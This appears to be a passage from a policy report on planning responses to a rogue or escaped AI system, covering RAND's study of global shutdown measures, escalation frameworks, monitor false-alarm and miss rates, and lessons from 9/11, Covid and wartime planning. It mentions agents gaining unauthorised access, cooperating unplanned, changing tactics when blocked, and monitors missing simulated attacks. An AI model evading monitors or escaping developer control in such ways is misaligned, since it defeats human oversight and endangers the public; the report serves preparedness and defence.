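Blocking one known kind of traffic can be fast, and many operators did it within an hour during the Slammer attack. Isolating a whole site takes longer because responders have to reach every company that provides a path into it, and one missed path may defeat the purpose. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to compel these companies ill-suited, untested or both. A plan could list each important site's connections, with a contact for each connection, and engineers could practise isolating the sites. The harm from isolating a site depends on who else uses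 the links, and it may affect the responders themselves if they coordinate over the same network.

### Vermeer's study of global measures

If an agent had already spread around the world, local measures might not be enough. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that might reach the whole globe and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It covers only the most extreme case, in which an AI system poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the government.

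**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** The military would detonate nuclear warheads in space, and the resulting pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses of unknown length between them. Vermeer sets out four assumptions that would all have to hold:

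- The pulses do enough damage to the right equipment. Ordinary buildings weaken them, and only a real detonation could settle by how much.
- The country has enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The attack hurts the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. It might wreck the power grid while leaving many computers intact.
- Other nuclear powers don't retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike.

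He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If responders know which sites to target, he would prefer that they cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the global internet. In one, the largest network companies would all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to route traffic, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. The US government would have to control almost all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

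Officials could instead shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. It would still be slow, because other computers keep copies of the addresses and most lookups would fail only after about a day.

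Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers a full physical shutdown infeasible unless engineers first rebuild the system so that people can disconnect it quickly.

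He thinks the routing and naming measures for a shutdown may be feasible for a while, but he doubts that either would stop a capable AI system. Both would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial controls. A shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

**Specialised tool AIs** would be narrow programs with little or no autonomy. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are highly speculative, and a tool that people can reliably control may be too constrained to defeat the rogue system. He suggests that access to the computing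 power of whole data centres might make up for this.

Vermeer would use the three options in layers, starting with tool AI and keeping the pulse as a last resort. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that coordination before a crisis could make other options available, and that prevention is therefore most important.

Vermeer's study bears directly on the argument from speed because he assumed a government that has to act alone and immediately, which leaves it only terrible options. This supports making arrangements with other countries and companies beforehand, although he didn't assess how well a coordinated response would work. Nothing in the study suggests that a better-written order would make an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown worth using.

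### Gruetzemacher's classes of response

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, builds a wider framework on its distinction between accidents and adversarial systems. Accidents suit automatic stops, which should be quick to reset. Adversarial systems call for measures that people authorise step by step, with each step needing authorisation at a higher level. Responders keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

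He sorts the measures into three classes according to how much critical infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Scale of disruption | For accidents | For adversarial systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic off switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, defensive AI |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdown, denying computing power, coordinated international action |
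| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Unlike Vermeer, Gruetzemacher would use tool AI mainly to remove a system that responders have already contained, because tool AI can't immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that the system depends on.

The classes come with a rule that the damage justifying a measure should be about as large as the damage the measure itself would do. Officials can use this rule to set escalation thresholds before an incident, if someone has estimated the damage each shutdown would do. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had no such estimates.

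Using the framework requires knowing whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of its scope. The distinction can be hard to make, as with the July agents. They began cooperating without anyone planning it, which resembles his accidental cases, but they also changed tactics when something blocked them. Not all of his measures for accidents are automatic, since a regulator has to decide on an emergency shutdown.

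No response plan could help where regaining control would be impossible, so he wants engineers to harden the world beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if very costly. His examples include robots whose hardware stops them unless people keep renewing a cryptographic authorisation, and large power systems that people can always shut down physically, whatever has happened to the computers that run them.

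The idea draws on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even an artificial superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* agrees that the attempt is worthwhile, partly because success would also protect against people who use AI to do harm. Gruetzemacher calls this work politically tractable, but he says it needs significant resources and an exhaustive list of the conditions to preserve, and he isn't sure which organisation could manage it.

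Hardening has to be done in advance, however long the response window is. This is a strong reason to start work early, but it does little to justify preparing contact lists in advance.

### Speed and false alarms

The fastest measures act before anyone has checked the alarm, so a mistake takes effect immediately, as it did in the market halts of August 2015. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs involved unauthorised access. If an automatic stop had caught all six but also misfired on one in every thousand harmless runs, a hypothetical rate, it would have halted about 141 harmless runs, and only about 4% of its stops would have been justified.

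On these figures, the stop is still worth having if each justified halt prevents at least 23.5 times as much damage as a mistaken one causes. Interrupting a test probably meets this condition, but shutting down a data centre that serves hundreds of other companies probably doesn't. A nationwide power cut would have to prevent enormous harm to meet it.

The calculation should also include only the harm that happens while a person checks the alarm. If staff can confirm or dismiss an alarm in 30 minutes, as OpenAI now expects, an automatic stop takes effect half an hour sooner. That may matter a great deal if an agent is copying access keys, but it makes almost no difference in a slow intrusion.

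Real monitors also miss things. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes 40 simulated attacks with ten monitoring trials each. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks, and they caught only eight every time. A company could make such a monitor more sensitive, but the monitor would then usually stop more harmless work.

Gruetzemacher wants automatic stops to fail safe, so that a broken stop disconnects the system instead of letting it run. This is sensible protection against tampering, but it adds another source of false alarms, because an ordinary fault in the stop would also shut the system down.

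For the most powerful measures, by contrast, pre-written decision rights would save little time. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for extremely high-confidence verification and the highest political authority, and acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly. A president who already has the legal power to black out a country will still want to review the evidence carefully first. It would be worrying if pre-written decision rights made that review much shorter.

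Written authority is most useful for the measures in between, such as isolating a data centre or cutting a company's network links. These do enough damage that a person should decide, but not so much that the decision has to go to a cabinet. Planners can also let a machine pause a single workload for an hour while people consider a stronger measure. This gives them an extra hour if the pause holds the agent, and a false alarm delays one job by an hour.

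### Making a shutdown less costly

Gruetzemacher suggests another way to shorten the response: reducing the harm that containment does. If leaders know that people will still have food, medicine and electricity after a shutdown, they are more likely to order one when they need to. This could save more time than writing procedures, because leaders would need less evidence before acting.

In an invented example, suppose a shutdown would cost $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the threat is real. A leader who weighs only the money should order it once she is more than 20% sure of the threat. If working fallbacks at hospitals and banks cut the cost to $200 million, that threshold would fall to 2%. If investigators needed 12 hours to raise her confidence from 2% to 20%, the fallbacks would save those 12 hours in the recognition stage, where a written plan helps least. That is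 as much time as the entire plan saved in the earlier example of a data-centre shutdown.

The example also shows the idea's limit. A government that acted at 2% confidence would be wrong 49 times in 50. Even if the harm from each mistake were acceptable, the public might not tolerate more than one or two.

Fallbacks are also much harder to provide than documents. Gruetzemacher's priorities include food supply, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare power capacity, and he notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Preparing a handful of hospitals could easily cost $20 million, as much as the plan in the earlier expected-value example. But this spending would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or power failure, so its value depends much less on whether an AI system ever escapes.

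Some of the preparation falls to the organisations that use AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises them to plan for a shutdown, since one could disrupt daily operations around the world. The government can't write that plan for them, because only a hospital, for example, knows which of its tasks depend on a particular AI service. A generator at the hospital also makes it easier to cut a region's power, but the cut won't stop the agent if the data centre has a generator too.

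However, staff still need instructions even when a company would lose little by shutting a system down. OpenAI would have lost little by pausing the test on 27 June, but its staff let it run.

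## What happens when the event differs from the plan

Written instructions can be wrong because planners have to guess what kind of incident will happen. If they guess badly, staff may follow a procedure that doesn't fit the incident, or lose time finding out that it doesn't.

This objection seems stronger against some parts of a plan than others. Which systems to shut down, and in what sequence, depends heavily on what has gone wrong, but who may give an order, how to reach that person and what the law allows should depend on it little. If so, a government that can't predict the incident could still settle authority, contacts and legal powers in advance, and wait until the event to choose which systems to shut down. Past emergencies partly support this.

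### The hijack procedure on 11 September 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a written procedure for hijackings in 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed how the procedure worked in practice, almost minute by minute.

Under the procedure, the pilot would report the hijacking by radio or through the transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft to radar. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort, and the Pentagon's command centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office. The order would then pass down through NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The fighter would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it.

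The Commission found that these steps assumed the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, there would be time to go through both chains of command, and the hijackers would not want to crash. All three assumptions were false that morning. Terrorists seized four airliners and turned off the transponders on three of them. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. The fourth, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back.

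A controller in Boston knew by about 8:25 that hijackers had taken American 11, the first of the four hijacked planes. FAA headquarters began to follow the procedure but didn't ask the Pentagon for fighters. From 8:34, Boston's managers bypassed the procedure and tried to reach the military themselves. They called a base in Atlantic City, unaware that it no longer kept fighters on alert. At 8:38 they reached the air defence sector for the north-east, nine minutes before American 11 hit the North Tower. That was the most warning the military had of any of the hijackings.

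A direct telephone number would have saved about 13 minutes. The fighters took off 15 minutes after Boston's call. If the call had come at 8:25, and the fighters had taken off after the same delay and flown at the speed they later flew to New York, they could have been over Manhattan at about 8:56, seven minutes before the second aircraft hit. But they would have had no target and no permission to fire, so a direct number alone would probably not have saved the South Tower.

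### An order that arrived too late

Permission to fire was the slowest part of the response, as the case of United 93 shows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:34 | FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking. |
| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested fighters. The FAA's national command centre replies that people well above them must decide. |
| 9:49 | The command centre tells headquarters that somebody will have to decide within about ten minutes. |
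| 10:03 | United 93 crashes. |
| 10:07 | The air defence sector first hears of the hijacking. |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorises fighters to shoot the aircraft down, not knowing that it has crashed. |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the air defence sector. |

The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not revolted. That left 39 to 49 minutes to respond after headquarters learned of the hijacking, but the order reached the sector only after 57 minutes.

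Officials understood before the September 11 attacks that only the president or the defence secretary could order a commercial aircraft shot down. But during the attacks the president had trouble reaching key officials by telephone, and the FAA did not join the Pentagon's emergency conference call for its first 48 minutes, partly because operators struggled to find secure telephone numbers. The FAA official who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people in charge.

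Even then, the sector's officers didn't pass the order to their pilots, because they weren't sure what the pilots should do with it. A separate group of fighters took off from a base near Washington at 10:42, at the Secret Service's request, and their lead pilot had permission to decide whether to fire. The president and vice president didn't know these fighters were in the air.

The case weakens the distinction between the two kinds of content. The chain of command didn't depend on who the hijackers were, but it did depend on how fast the hijacking unfolded. It suited a hijacking that lasted for hours and was useless in one that left 40 minutes to respond. A plan for AI incidents would therefore need decision rights for incidents of different speeds, such as a rule on who may act if a minister doesn't answer within ten minutes.

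Faster authorization to shoot would also have been dangerous. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney repeated the order to shoot, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter.

### The grounding of 4,500 aircraft

Another measure improvised that same morning also worked. At 9:25 a manager at the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs in the country. The command centre gave the order while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, after learning of the attack on the Pentagon, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 landed without incident. Dwyre (2021) writes in *Shutting Down the Sky* that commercial and private flights had cleared US airspace by 12:16, a little over two and a half hours after Sliney's order.

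On September 11, 2001, the FAA could order all civilian flights grounded without knowing which aircraft the hijackers controlled. Controllers could carry out the order with skills they used every day, and the FAA could reach nearly every pilot in the air. The hijackers would have ignored the order, but it stopped new flights from leaving and made any aircraft that stayed in the air easier to notice.

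Officials may have improvised less of the grounding than it first appears. According to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), they used key procedures from a Cold War plan for clearing the skies in a defence emergency, without formally invoking it. Air defence exercises had grounded civil aircraft across most of the United States and Canada for several hours in 1960, 1961 and 1962. As far as the public record shows, nobody had tested the plan in the field since. If the old plan did help, procedures written for Soviet bombers were useful in a different kind of attack, 39 years after their last known rehearsal.

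The closest AI equivalent to grounding all US flights on 11 September 2001 is an order to pause every agent at a company, which doesn't require anyone to know which agents are misbehaving. It would do little against an agent that had already escaped the company's control, just as the grounding order did little against planes that had already been hijacked. It would also be expensive. Commercial flights didn't resume until 13 September, and a normal weekday had about 40,000 of them.

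### Britain's influenza plan

On 11 September, officials discovered within hours that their procedure was wrong. Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic for years before Covid-19, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its influenza preparations were inadequate for Covid-19. The inquiry also found that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable, according to The National (2024).

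The government's 2011 strategy concentrated on coping with an influenza virus that nobody could stop from spreading, so it gave ministers little help in deciding whether to try to stop this one. Content based on that kind of assumption is likely to fail when the event differs from the plan.

But parts of Britain's preparations that had little to do with the type of virus failed too. Pulse reports that the inquiry criticised a lack of adequate leadership, coordination and oversight in the years before the pandemic, and a failure to learn from earlier exercises and outbreaks. Health and social care services were also running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. These weaknesses would also have done harm in an influenza pandemic, so the mismatch between plan and virus cannot be the only cause of Britain's more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid by the end of 2023. Civil Service World's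 *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* quotes the inquiry as saying that better processes might have avoided some of the human and financial cost.

Legal preparation carried over better to a different virus. Officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, and they saved drafting time by using it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020.

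The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, recommended a new pandemic strategy and a national exercise to test it at least every three years. That interval would be far too long for AI, given how quickly models are getting better at cyberattacks.

### The Government War Book

British officials began preparing the Government War Book in 1911. It set out which orders each department would issue as war approached, which is much of what people now want from an AI loss-of-control plan.

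The government first used it on 29 July 1914. According to History Today's *Spying for the Kaiser*, the Cabinet agreed that morning to begin an official "Precautionary Period". A telegram written for this purpose went to every naval squadron, and after lunch the prime minister crossed Whitehall to have the army send the same warning. By half past three the last telegram had gone and the army was recalling troops from leave. Later orders were already in the printed book. Britain declared war six days later.

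Some of the telegrams officials drafted for use in the colonies left a blank for the enemy's name, so a clerk could complete one in seconds, whichever country the enemy turned out to be.

In a later edition, according to a catalogue description at The National Archives, the main measures of the precautionary stage took effect automatically once ministers declared it, while others needed separate Cabinet decisions. Similarly, one decision in an AI plan could trigger inexpensive steps that are easy to reverse, such as calling in experts and preserving logs, while ministers could keep the decision to shut systems down for themselves.

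Officials used the War Book again in 1939. The National Archives' *Preparation for War* lists an Admiralty file from that year on carrying out the book's measures. On 24 August, ten days before Britain declared war, Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject. The government was less successful at predicting what the enemy would do. It expected heavy bombing at once and moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in the first days of September. Sustained bombing began a year later, after many of the evacuees had gone home.

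This case supports the distinction more clearly than the others, because the powers and messages worked even though the forecast of the attack was wrong. But it was also an easy test, since both wars followed days of open crisis between governments and ministers had no trouble recognising what was coming. The War Book shows how much time a plan can save on authorisation and execution, but it isn't evidence that officials would know when to use one.

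### Research on planning and improvisation

Sociologists have studied emergencies like these since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by going to the scene and interviewing responders. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) drew on about four decades of this work, including studies done since 1963 by the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware.

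His first criterion is that planners should concentrate less on the document than on the process, which includes meetings, drills, mutual aid agreements and informal contacts between organisations. He warns that communities sometimes think they are prepared merely because they have a written plan, and that writing it can distract them from this more important work. When Boston called Atlantic City, for example, anyone who had regularly worked with the air defence sector would probably have known that the base was no longer on alert.

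Another criterion is that plans should be general rather than specific to one hazard. Quarantelli reports that the same kinds of warning persuade people to leave their homes whether the danger is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. This is the broadest evidence that some preparation carries over from one kind of event to another.

This evidence comes from observation, not from trials that gave plans to some towns and withheld them from others. Quarantelli also leaves out catastrophes, which he considers different in kind from disasters and thinks require different planning in some ways. The worst AI scenarios would probably count as catastrophes. Unlike a cyclone, an AI could also monitor warnings and change its behavior to evade responders.

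He also cautions that responding quickly can do harm. Firefighters normally respond as fast as they can, but when a chemical is unidentified, they should wait until they know what it is. Some fire departments that responded at their usual speed turned small chemical accidents into large ones. Ambulance crews who rush everyone to hospital after a disaster can overwhelm the emergency rooms. A fast response to an AI incident could also do harm. For example, OpenAI's quick server rebuild in July 2026 erased the agents' message board before the incident's leaders knew about it.

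Improvisation is unavoidable in a large emergency, partly because nobody can list all the participants beforehand. Quarantelli cites a Canadian study that counted 346 organisations at a single fire in 1990. The sociologist Gary Kreps argued in 1991 that preparation makes people better at improvising, and Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* develops this point. A plan can keep things such as roles and resources stable while people work out the rest. Responders need preparation to stay clear and efficient, but they also need to improvise when conditions change.

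Kendra and Wachtendorf base their account on New York after 11 September. Researchers from the Disaster Research Center arrived within two days of the attack and spent more than 750 hours over two months observing meetings, checkpoints and supply centres. They also collected internal documents and press reports.

The city's emergency operations centre and its equipment were in a building that burned and collapsed that day. Officials moved through temporary sites and then rebuilt the centre on a cruise-ship pier, which they had reserved for a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. Many of the agencies knew one another from training together, and they re-created their working relationships at the pier every day.

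About 500,000 people left Lower Manhattan by boat on the day of the attack, according to Coast Guard officials. Nobody had planned an evacuation of that size. One officer called it "ad hoc", while another saw it as an extension of a plan to rescue thousands of people from a stricken ferry. The Coast Guard let its inspectors on the waterfront, who could see the crowd and the boats, decide when a boat could exceed its legal passenger limit. The air defence response lacked roughly this kind of delegation.

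The researchers weren't there for the evacuation, so their account relies on what officials said afterwards and on published reports. It also describes a success in a city with experienced crews and an unusual number of boats, so it doesn't show how often improvisation fails.

Kendra and Wachtendorf also describe problems with improvising. The city introduced new software for tracking supplies in the middle of the response, and staff had to learn it while they worked. Health and construction officials quarrelled over how to wash contaminated trucks. One supervisor had about 20 access badges for a larger workforce, so workers entered 19 at a time, and someone carried the badges back out for the next group. This got a building repaired, but in a response to an AI system that can impersonate people, a similar workaround for identity checks could let the system in.

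*Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* argues that improvisation is a distinct capacity, not a sign that planning has failed. If so, the people running AI exercises should sometimes take the plan away from players halfway through, or give them an incident that doesn't match it.

### Plans that reassure without working

The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that some plans are meant to work. In *Mission Improbable*, he examined preparations for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear attack. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because they had no chance of succeeding but gave organisations and the public a symbol of control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes organisations that plan unrealistically to reassure people that they can handle emergencies threatening thousands or even millions of lives.

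Such a plan can do harm before an event, because ministers who believe they could shut down an escaped AI system may accept more dangerous systems or spend less on prevention. It can also do harm during the event. Kendra and Wachtendorf observe that when a plan serves as proof of competence, departing from it looks like failure, so staff have a reason to keep following it after it has stopped making sense.

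Plans written after a real incident can have the same problem. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that organisations often publish lessons from a disaster to prove that somebody has "done something", and that these documents generally don't address the disaster's real causes. The rules that AI companies announced after July 2026 deserve the same suspicion until someone has tested them.

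Clarke chose to study extreme, rare emergencies, so his findings don't apply to every plan. AI loss of control is close to his cases, but some parts of a plan for it are easier to test than others. Officials can call every number on a contact list, and a company can practice pausing all its agents at a quiet time. Nobody can rehearse a global internet shutdown, so a plan that relies on one is probably a fantasy document.

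### Whether a misfitting plan still saves time

People who favour planning reply that even a plan for the wrong event saves time. In the invented data-centre example, the plan cut the response from 20 hours to 8, saving nine hours on authorisation and three on execution. If engineers had prepared to disconnect the wrong data centre and had to improvise at the right one, they would lose the three hours saved on execution but keep the nine saved on authorisation. They would finish in 11 hours, still inside a 12-hour window. The expected-value calculation undervalued such plans because it counted every misfit as a complete loss.

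Critics answer that a plan can keep people focused on the event it was written for. In the same example, if the plan led investigators to pursue the wrong cause for two hours, the response would take 13 hours and miss the window. If they pursued it for more than nine hours, the government would have done better without the plan.

Air traffic controllers misread two of the hijackings on 11 September. When American 11 stopped answering and its transponder went off, a supervisor told the controller to follow the standard procedure for an aircraft with no radio. When American 77 disappeared from their screens, controllers in Indianapolis concluded that it had crashed. They asked for a search for wreckage while the plane flew undetected towards Washington for 36 minutes.

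The fighters that took off from Virginia at 9:30 were looking for American 11, which had hit the North Tower 43 minutes earlier. They flew east over the ocean, partly because of a generic flight plan designed to get aircraft out of local airspace quickly, and were about 150 miles away when American 77 struck the Pentagon. Nobody had told their lead pilot about the hijackings, and when he saw the smoke he thought of Russian cruise missiles. The flight plan had been made general so that it would suit any emergency, which gives some reason to doubt general instructions.

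Still, the plans weren't the main cause of every one of these mistakes. The Indianapolis controllers didn't know about the other hijackings, so a crash was a sensible guess. People also settle on familiar explanations when they have no detailed plan, as OpenAI's staff may have done when they judged that the June alert didn't require them to stop the test. The critics' argument counts against planning only where a plan makes people more likely to do this.

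Planners can reduce the danger by writing down their assumptions and the signs that would prove them wrong. The hijack procedure depended on the aircraft not trying to disappear. If planners had written this down, the loss of American 11's transponder at 8:21 would have been a reason to drop the procedure's slow chain of approvals 25 minutes before the first crash. An AI plan might similarly depend on the agent running only on its developer's computers. If staff found evidence of a copy anywhere else, they would then know to abandon the prepared shutdown sequence but keep using the contacts and legal powers. One person on the response team should be assigned to watch for such signs, because the people carrying out a plan are busy and have reason to hope that it fits.
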